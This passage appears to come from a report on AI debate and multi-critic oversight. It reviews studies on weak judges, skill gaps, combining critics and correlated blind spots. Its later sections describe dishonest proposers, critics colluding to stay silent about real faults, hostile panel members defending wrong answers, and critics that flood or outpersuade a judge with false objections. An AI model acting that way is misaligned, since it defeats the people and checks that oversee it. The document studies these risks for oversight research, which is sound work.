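The last column of the table shows how much the critic changed the judge's macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the judge's performance on correct answers and on wrong ones. If 60% of answers are correct, a judge that accepts everything has 60% accuracy but a macro-F1 of 37.5%.

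| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Solved alone by debater / judge | Change in macro-F1, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Visual puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 |
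| Visual puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 |

The three large gains were statistically significant, but a simpler prompt reduced the gain for the larger Qwen pair to 7.3 points. Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting wrong answers they would otherwise have accepted.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. The two pairs that didn't benefit met neither condition. Their critics were no better than their judges at classifying answers, and the judges checked less once they had a critique to read. When the smaller gpt-oss model reached a correct verdict, it had checked the answer 67–82% of the time without a critic and 16–31% of the time with one.

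Later results make the second part of the condition less certain. A June 2026 update to *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports the judges' recall, a measure of how often they recognise the right verdict. For the larger Qwen pair on programming, recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, which explains some of the drop. But the researchers suspect that the judge mostly approved whatever the critic said, although it had appeared to check nearly every answer. A judge that does this can be accurate with a good critic even if it can't resist a bad one.

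The update also added mathematics, where debate between the gpt-oss pair did improve on consultancy, in which the proposer argues unopposed. The judge's macro-F1 was 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with consultancy, but it was 0.750 when the judge read only the solution. The critic apparently kept the proposer's arguments from misleading the judge but added no useful information about the solution. Debate beat this solution-only baseline by about 5 points or more in four of the eight combinations of model pair and task.

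These experiments didn't test unequal debaters, since the proposer and critic were always the same model. All the pairings were also within one model family, so the results don't show how a critic from another developer would perform. There were only five pairings, and Elasky and colleagues describe their condition as a hypothesis. Still, the condition suggests that a critic needs to outperform the judge, which is much easier than matching the proposer.

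Debates with only an opening critique also worked as well as debates with rebuttals. If this holds for mixed pairs, a critic that is good at finding faults but poor at rebuttal could still be useful, at least for checking finished answers.

### Human and AI judges

The October 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues lets us compare human and AI judges when the debaters are equally skilled. The table shows the percentage of judges who chose the true statement before and after the debate. The researchers did not plant any beliefs in these AI judges.

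| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only the gains for people and GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. People improved more than any of the AI judges, but they also had more to correct. By design, about half of them began with a false belief about the general topic, while most of the AI judges already knew most of the answers.

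Carro and colleagues also tried to match the groups by telling half of the AI judges to hold the false belief. Among judges given that instruction, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. These results are hard to interpret because a model that keeps defending a belief it was told to hold may just be following instructions. The clearest sign that debate can mislead a judge is that the accuracy of Gemma, a very small model, fell by 25 points even though neither debater was more skilled.

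The Elo formula gives a rough estimate of how large a skill gap each kind of judge could tolerate. If a judge is right in a fraction a of debates between equally skilled debaters, arguing for the truth is equivalent to a lead of u = 400·log₁₀(a/(1−a)) Elo points. Once the stronger debater's lead exceeds u, it will win more often than not even when it defends a falsehood.

| Judges and questions | Accuracy with equal debaters | Largest tolerable gap |
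|---|---|---|
| People, hidden stories (Khan and colleagues) | 88% | about 350 points |
| GPT-4-Turbo, hidden stories (Khan and colleagues) | 76% | about 200 points |
| Groups of people, confidence-weighted vote (Carro and colleagues) | 65.3% | about 110 points |
| Individual people, little-known technologies (Carro and colleagues) | 57.6% | about 50 points |

These figures are only a rough guide, because they assume that all questions are equally hard and that both debaters gain the same advantage from being right. But the range is wide, and a skill gap that barely matters when the debaters can quote from a text may be enough for the wrong answer to win when they can't.

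### How much work must the honest debater do?

Theorists also ask whether an honest debater can beat a dishonest one with far more computing power. In the original theory of debate, the honest side might need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, which no real system could carry out. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces protocols that avoid this.

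The debaters argue over written records of their reasoning. Suppose A and B each work through a million-step calculation and reach different answers. Their records must first differ at some step, and the judge can settle the dispute by checking that one step.

In the simplest version, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T, where T is the number of steps needed to solve the problem. For a million-step problem, that is about 20 million steps, ignoring constant factors. The honest debater wins however much computation its opponent uses, and the number of human judgments needed stays fixed as the problem grows.

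This guarantee protects an honest debater that has less computing power than its opponent, but only if the honest debater can do the task. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that it can write out the complete reasoning in a form that people could verify with enough time. The guarantee would therefore cover a slower critic that could work through the proposer's derivation, but not one that couldn't follow it or couldn't tell which of two versions of a step was right.

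Prover–estimator debate, which the same three researchers proposed in 2025, is meant for arguments that nobody can check in full. An honest debater should be able to win with about as much computation as its opponent uses. The proof assumes that the conclusion is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities assigned to the smaller claims don't overturn it. Because the honest debater needs comparable computation, the result is less helpful when it has far fewer resources than its opponent.

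### When is a weaker but different critic better?

The joint-miss formula from the section on shared mistakes can be used to weigh difference against skill. All the values here are invented. Suppose that the proposer misses 20% of errors. A near-copy also misses 20%, and the correlation between their misses is r = 0.9. The share that both miss is

0.2 × 0.2 + 0.9 × √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 18.4%.

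A critic from another developer misses 40% of errors, twice as many, but r is only 0.3. With these values, the share of errors that both miss is 13.9%.

The different critic is better here despite being much weaker. Its advantage would disappear if it missed about 63% of errors. At 65%, the joint figure would be 18.7%.

That is a generous allowance, and it depends heavily on how closely the near-copy's misses match the proposer's. If r for the near-copy is lower, the different critic has less room to be weak:

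| r for the near-copy | Both proposer and near-copy miss | Miss rate at which the different critic (r = 0.3) loses its advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 18.4% | 63% |
| 0.7 | 15.2% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 12.0% | 32% |

The break-even point also depends on the different critic's r. If that r is 0.45, close to the earlier rough estimate for models with different developers and architectures, the break-even point in the first row falls from 63% to about 47%.

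A critic that finds an error still has to convince the judge of it. Of the 20% of errors that the proposer misses, the near-copy finds 1.6 percentage points and the different critic finds 6.1. If the near-copy convinces the judge 90% of the time, the different critic needs to convince the judge only 24% of the time to expose as many errors. A critic whose knowledge differs greatly from the proposer's can therefore make up for being poor at persuasion.

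All of this assumes that the proposer is honest and corrects every error it sees. A dishonest proposer would leave those errors in, and the critic would have to catch them alone. The correlation would then no longer matter, and the near-copy would miss 20% of errors while the different critic would miss 40%. With these values, the different critic loses its overall advantage once the proposer is dishonest about more than roughly 18% of errors. This estimate ignores collusion, which could make the near-copy useless against a dishonest proposer.

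### Are models from different developers evenly matched?

Models from different developers can be very close in skill on some tasks. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the visual puzzles and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 60.5%, a difference too small to be meaningful with 120 puzzles. General ratings can be just as close. In the early-2025 ratings that Engels and colleagues used, OpenAI's best model was only 21 points ahead of Google's, which predicts that people would prefer its answer 53% of the time.

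But models that solve problems equally well may not find faults equally well. In debates about the same puzzles, the judge's macro-F1 was 0.906 for the Gemini pair and 0.773 for the Claude pair. Each judge's score was within 3 points of its critic's, so Gemini 3.1 Pro was probably the better critic by at least 7 points. However, each critic examined its own model's answers, so Gemini's errors may just have been easier to spot.

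Both models have newer successors, so the exact gap in late 2026 can't be inferred from these figures. They do show that a leaderboard isn't enough to determine whether two models are evenly matched in debate.

### Evening up the match

The simplest remedy is to give the weaker debater more computation. Khan and colleagues raised a debater's rating by sampling several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most persuasive. The benefit levelled off after 16 samples for GPT-4-Turbo, and the choice of model mattered more than the number of samples. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that choosing the best of four arguments, instead of using the first, made little difference to judge accuracy.

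Extra attempts help only with faults the critic sometimes finds. Suppose it misses 40% of errors on a first reading, and that on each further attempt it has a one-in-five chance of spotting each error in half of this group and no chance of spotting the rest. Ten more independent attempts would reduce its miss rate to about 22%, but no number of attempts would bring it below 20%. Someone also has to pick out the valid objection, and choosing the most persuasive one may reward a false objection.

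The alternative is to limit the stronger debater. Giving the proposer less time would make its answer worse, which defeats the purpose of using a strong model. Restricting how it defends the answer does less harm. Word limits are one way to do this, but restricting the kind of evidence may work better. In tests by Khan and colleagues, judges were most accurate when the debaters could use only quotations, and least accurate when they could use only their own arguments. Free argument gave the debater with the wrong answer more room to mislead. In a debate about a program, a test input and its output would serve the same purpose as a quotation.

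Developers can also assign roles by skill. Making the weaker model the critic is often reasonable because checking is easier than solving. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, debaters solved 60–74% of problems but correctly classified 76–91% of answers, so a model may recognise a wrong solution to a problem it can't solve. However, the same researchers cite earlier evidence that larger models' answers are harder to criticise. A weaker critic that succeeds on its own model's answers may therefore not succeed on those of a stronger proposer.

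Reversing the roles would give the harder scrutiny to the worse answers. That makes sense for supervising the weaker model, but it leaves unsupervised the stronger model, whose answers people are least able to check.

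## Do several critics catch more than one?

A developer who can't find one critic that is both skilled and different from the proposer can use several. Several critics have more chances to find an error, but also more chances to object to a correct answer, and the judge has to evaluate everything they write. So the benefit depends on how the developer combines the critics' work.

### Ways to combine critics

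In the simplest arrangement, each critic examines the answer alone and the judge reads all the critiques. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tried something close to this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), with one model writing eight critiques of each summary. A program removed duplicates and ranked the rest by the model's own estimate of their helpfulness. People could then consult this list while looking for faults in the summary.

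Some of the summaries contained a flaw that their authors had hidden on purpose. People found the flaw 45% of the time with the list and 27% without it. The authors considered 71% of the criticisms people made with the list valid, compared with 73% when people worked alone, so the extra criticisms were about as sound as the rest.

Critics can also read one another's work before they finish. A critic may then drop a mistaken objection or improve another critic's good one, but it may also defer to the others. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, describes an earlier pilot in which reviewers who could see previous conclusions just confirmed them. The pilot wasn't peer reviewed, and Song doesn't rely on it, but it is a reason to have critics write independently first.

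A third option is to have a selector read all the critiques and pass only the strongest objection to the judge. This saves the judge time, but the judge never sees an objection that the selector doesn't understand. *RTLC* (2026) describes a selector for a related task, in which one model gives several verdicts on the same question. The selector reads the question and every verdict, so it can reject a wrong majority. It added 0.9 percentage points to accuracy, compared with 13.1 points from better prompting and from sampling several verdicts. Once there are enough verdicts to choose from, only the selector's skill limits the result. In debate, a selector from the proposer's own lineage would be a poor choice because it might screen out the objections that the proposer couldn't have thought of.

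### One objection or a majority?

Suppose five critics each wrongly object to 10% of correct answers, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all five accept a correct answer is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so at least one wrongly objects in 41% of cases. A developer who rejects an answer only when at least three critics object would reject 0.9% of correct answers.

The table shows what each rule does to real errors, again assuming independence.

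| Rule for rejecting an answer | Correct answers rejected | Errors caught if each critic finds 60% | Errors caught if each critic finds 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One critic objects, working alone | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Any of five critics objects | 41% | 99% | 83% |
| At least three of five object | 0.9% | 68% | 16% |

A majority vote works well for errors that most critics can see, but it does worse than a single critic on errors that most of them miss. Developers hope to catch these errors by adding different models. If only one critic has the knowledge to spot a fault, a majority vote will never catch it.

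Rejecting an answer whenever any critic objects also means losing many correct answers. If 80 of 100 answers are correct, five critics that err independently and each find 60% of errors would have the developer reject nearly all 20 wrong answers and about 33 correct ones. Real critics share some mistakes, so they would raise fewer false alarms but catch fewer errors. Counting objections can mislead, because three critics may wrongly object to three different lines. A developer who wants agreement should require the critics to identify the same fault.

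In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) tested the any-objection rule on database queries. They took the six best of 15 open models and formed every possible committee of one to six members. A committee accepted a query only if all its members judged it correct. The researchers then ran each query on ten test databases to check whether it was correct.

Some single judges accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. Committees of four or five accepted few wrong queries but also rejected more correct ones. Committees of two or three strong models did slightly better than the best single judge at separating right from wrong, while those with weaker members tended to do worse. Ullah and Serwadda didn't test majority voting, so their results don't show whether it would work better than the rule they used.

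A single critic faces the same trade-off when it makes more claims. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise code. It caught more planted bugs than paid reviewers, who typically spent about fifty minutes on each program, but it also invented more bugs. Critiques with more claims were more likely to include both the real bug and a false one. When reviewers edited the model's critiques, they caught about as many bugs as the model alone and invented fewer. This suggests that a developer can tolerate critics that object too often if someone competent checks the objections.

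Developers can also give some critics more influence than others. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two ways to combine critics that mark false passages in a text. One averages the marks equally, and the other learns a weight for each critic based on how well its marks match known answers. Learned weights reduce the harm from unreliable critics. But a low weight could suppress the only critic that detects a certain kind of error, as could a rule that removes the weakest member of a population.

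### How many independent critics is a group worth?

Suppose that each critic gives a score for how likely the answer is to be correct, and that the developer averages the scores. If the errors in k scores all have the same variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation r, the variance of their average is

σ²·[1 + (k−1)r] / k.

The average of n independent scores would have variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent critics:

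n = k / (1 + (k−1)r).

Five critics with r = 0.3 count as 5/2.2, or about 2.3, independent critics. Three with r = 0.77, the average correlation that Spiro found between forecasting errors, count as about 1.2. n can't exceed 1/r no matter how many critics the developer adds, so the limit is 3.3 in the first case and 1.3 in the second. The limit of 1.3 is too pessimistic for critics, because the forecasts' errors were all measured against the same outcome, which raises their correlation.

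Critics' verdicts, like models' answers, can correlate just because they are accurate, which inflates r. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) uses the same formula for repeated verdicts from one model and avoids this problem by calculating r separately for correct and incorrect answers.

The formula strictly concerns the variance of an average, so it doesn't tell us how often every critic misses the same error. Imagine three critics that each miss half of all errors. Each pair misses a quarter of them together, as two independent critics would, so r = 0 and the formula counts three critics. That leaves at least two possibilities:

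| Share of errors | Possibility 1: who misses them | Possibility 2: who misses them |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | A and B | A only |
| 25% | A and C | B only |
| 25% | B and C | C only |
| 25% | Nobody | All three |

Under the first possibility, the critics together catch every error. Under the second, they all miss the same quarter of the errors. Correlations between pairs of critics aren't enough to tell these cases apart, so a developer who wants to act whenever any critic objects has to count the errors that all the critics miss.

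In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families each labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences, for example by saying whether one followed from the other. The correct label was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the formula the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges.

A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On two other sets of questions, the best model beat the vote by 6.5 and 2.5 points. A developer wouldn't know in advance which model was best, but the vote added little and used nine times as many model calls.

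The results are better for a developer looking for a single useful objection. All nine models were wrong on only 51 of the 1,000 items. About 2.6 independent judges with the same average error rate of 32% would all be wrong equally often, so on this measure the group was worth somewhat more than the formula implies. At least one model was right on each of the other 949 items, but on 659 of those at least one other model was wrong, so the difficulty was in telling which answer was correct.

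A much larger group didn't raise the effective number. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models on the same kinds of questions and found that they counted as only 2.0 to 2.2 independent votes. The choice of members mattered more. Starting with the five or seven most accurate models, the researchers replaced up to two of them with models whose mistakes differed more from the rest. The replacements ranked 15th to 32nd in individual accuracy, yet the group's accuracy rose slightly, by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The strong models they replaced had mostly duplicated the others' votes. Choosing members this way requires questions with known answers.

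### Two reviews from one model, or one each from two

A second critic should help more than a second attempt by the first critic, or the developer could save the trouble of using two models. Song compared these options with an equal number of reviews. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and planted 150 errors in them. Models then reviewed each piece without seeing the original request. These are the shares of planted errors that each pair of reviews found:

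| Pair of reviews | Errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude twice | 42.7% |
| Claude once, GPT-5.4 once | 56.7% |
| GPT-5.4 twice | 52.4% |

The mixed pair beat two Claude reviews by 14 points (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22.0). On the 29 pieces that allowed the comparison, it led two GPT-5.4 reviews by 4.1 points (interval −2.1 to 10.3). Most of the gain over two Claude reviews may therefore have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from using two different models. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better as a reviewer than Claude alone.

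Song's counts also give a rough value of r for finding faults, which the question-answering studies could only approximate. The first Claude review missed 94 of the 150 errors, the GPT-5.4 review missed 86, and both missed 65, so r is about 0.31. Claude's two least successful reviews found 37 and 29 errors, and 45 different errors between them, which gives an r of about 0.54. The value is lower for the two different models, as expected, but Claude's results varied so much between runs that a single pair of reviews is weak evidence.

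The program that matched reviews to errors may have undercounted the errors Claude found in one run, because it worked mainly with Korean text and 20 of the 30 Claude reviews were in English. It could also count an error as found when a reviewer pointed to the right line for the wrong reason. Claude planted the errors, so it presumably understood them, and a different critic might be more useful for errors it doesn't understand. Song matched the number of reviews but not the computation each one used.

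False alarms were common. Only about 30% of the Claude and GPT-5.4 reviewers' reports matched a planted error, although some of the rest may have been real faults that nobody planted. Critics from other developers also raised a kind of false alarm that a copy of the proposer would be less likely to raise. By a rough keyword count, about 7% of their unmatched reports claimed that a feature or tool didn't exist, perhaps because the critics hadn't learned about it in training.

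A fair test should also include a condition with no critic. *The Critic Can Hurt* (2026) examined critics that guide an automatic search for good machine-learning models, and found that adding one could make the result worse. Because the search kept the best model found so far, it tolerated random errors by the critic, but not errors that consistently pushed it in one direction. The paper recommends comparing any critic with a no-critic control that has the same budget. Adding more critics will likewise average out random mistakes, but not a bias they all share.

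### What happens when one member is hostile?

Adding critics from more sources raises the chance that one of them is trying to mislead the rest. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) measured the damage such a model can do in consensus debate. Three models debated each mathematics problem for five rounds.

The researchers compared three panels that differed in one member. The same-model panel had three copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The honest-mixed panel replaced one copy with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The hostile-mixed panel also included gpt-oss-120b but instructed it to defend a plausible wrong answer. The figures below describe only the honest Llamas. A harmful revision is any change that ends in a wrong answer, even if the previous answer was also wrong.

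| Panel | Answers revised after the first round | Revisions that were harmful | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-model | 12% | 89% | 42% |
| Honest-mixed | 42% | 35% | 71% |
| Hostile-mixed | 44% | 90% | 22% |

The honest outsider made the Llama models revise their answers much more often, usually for the better. The hostile outsider made them revise several times as often, so harmful revisions rose from 11% to 40% of all opportunities. Final accuracy fell by almost half, even though the share of revisions that were harmful rose only from 89% to 90%.

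Nilayam and colleagues also calculate how likely an outsider would have to be hostile before including it stops being worthwhile. Let q be that probability. Including an outsider lowers the share of harmful revisions by 53.9 points if it is honest and raises it by 0.9 points if it is hostile. The expected effect is zero when

53.9·(1 − q) = 0.9·q,

so the break-even probability is 53.9/(53.9 + 0.9), or about 98%. On this measure, a developer should include an outsider that is almost certainly hostile.

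That conclusion depends on a measure that barely reflects the damage. An honest outsider raises final accuracy by 29.3 points and a hostile one lowers it by 20.0, so the break-even probability that the outsider is hostile is about 59%. For a panel of much smaller models on easier problems, the reported figure is 77%, but final accuracy gives about 34%. Both calculations also treat losing a correct answer as no worse than missing a correction. A developer who considers it worse should require more confidence that the outsider is honest.

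In another experiment, the panel already had a hostile member, a copy of Llama instructed to give wrong answers. On problems that all the honest members had first answered correctly, at least one honest member ended up wrong 31% of the time with two honest Llamas, and 6% of the time when gpt-oss-120b replaced one of them. With GPT-4.1 in place of Llama, having a different model as one of the honest members reduced this rate from 9.1% to 5.4% on the same problems, and from 7.3% to 2.6% on science questions.

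Part of the fall from 31% to 6% may have occurred because the outsider is harder to mislead than the Llama it replaced. The outsider counts as one of the honest members, so this would lower the figure even if it did nothing to protect the remaining Llama. It was probably also much better at mathematics, since it raised the Llamas' accuracy so sharply. A third model as weak as Llama but from another developer would have shown how much the difference in developer mattered.

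These were consensus debates, and the hostile members were only following a prompt. A colluding critic in judged debate would instead keep quiet about a real fault. In another test, a bare wrong answer did about as much harm as one with an elaborate false derivation. This suggests that the honest models reacted more to the presence of a confident dissenter than to its reasoning, and a judge that did the same would be easy to mislead.

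### Can one honest critic break a silence?

If four critics don't report a fault, whether because they share a blind spot or are colluding, a fifth can still expose it. One honest critic is enough in principle, but it has to find and explain the fault, and the judge has to believe it over the other four.

Saunders and colleagues found that their models could often detect that an answer was flawed without writing a criticism that identified the flaw, and this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. An honest critic may therefore appear to have found nothing wrong even when it has detected a flaw.

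A judge that only counts objections would have good reason to ignore the honest critic. The critics in the earlier example each object to 60% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones. If 20% of answers are wrong, the odds that an answer is wrong start at 1 to 4. One objection multiplies those odds by 0.6/0.1 = 6, and each silent critic multiplies them by 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. With one objection and four silences, the odds fall to about 1 to 17, so the judge should now put the chance that the answer is wrong below 6%, down from 20% before it heard from the critics.

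This reasoning assumes that the silent critics are independent and honest. If all four are copies that always react the same way, their silence counts only once, and the chance that the answer is wrong is 40%. If they are colluding, the judge learns nothing from their silence, and the chance is 60%. The judge therefore needs to know which critics share a lineage, but even then it can't tell from the number of silent critics whether they are colluding.

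The judge has to check a lone critic's objection directly to settle the disagreement. In the earlier forty-line proof, a critic can point to line 23 and give an example of a gap that keeps shrinking but never falls below 1. The judge can confirm this regardless of what the other critics say. If the judge can't check the objection, or makes the same mistake as the other critics, the lone critic will probably lose.

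Checking objections also reduces the number of correct answers rejected because of false alarms. Suppose each critic falsely objects to 10% of correct answers and the judge dismisses four out of five of those objections. Each critic then causes the judge to reject 2% of correct answers, and five independent critics together cause it to reject 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%, instead of 41%. That is about the same as the rate from acting on every objection from a single critic. If the judge dismisses only half of the false objections, the figure for five critics is 23%.

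A hostile critic can raise so many false objections that the judge runs out of time or patience before reaching the true one. Developers can limit each critic to one objection and require it to name the exact step that fails. A selector that forwards only the most persuasive objection is also risky, because a hostile critic could block a true objection by writing a more persuasive false one.
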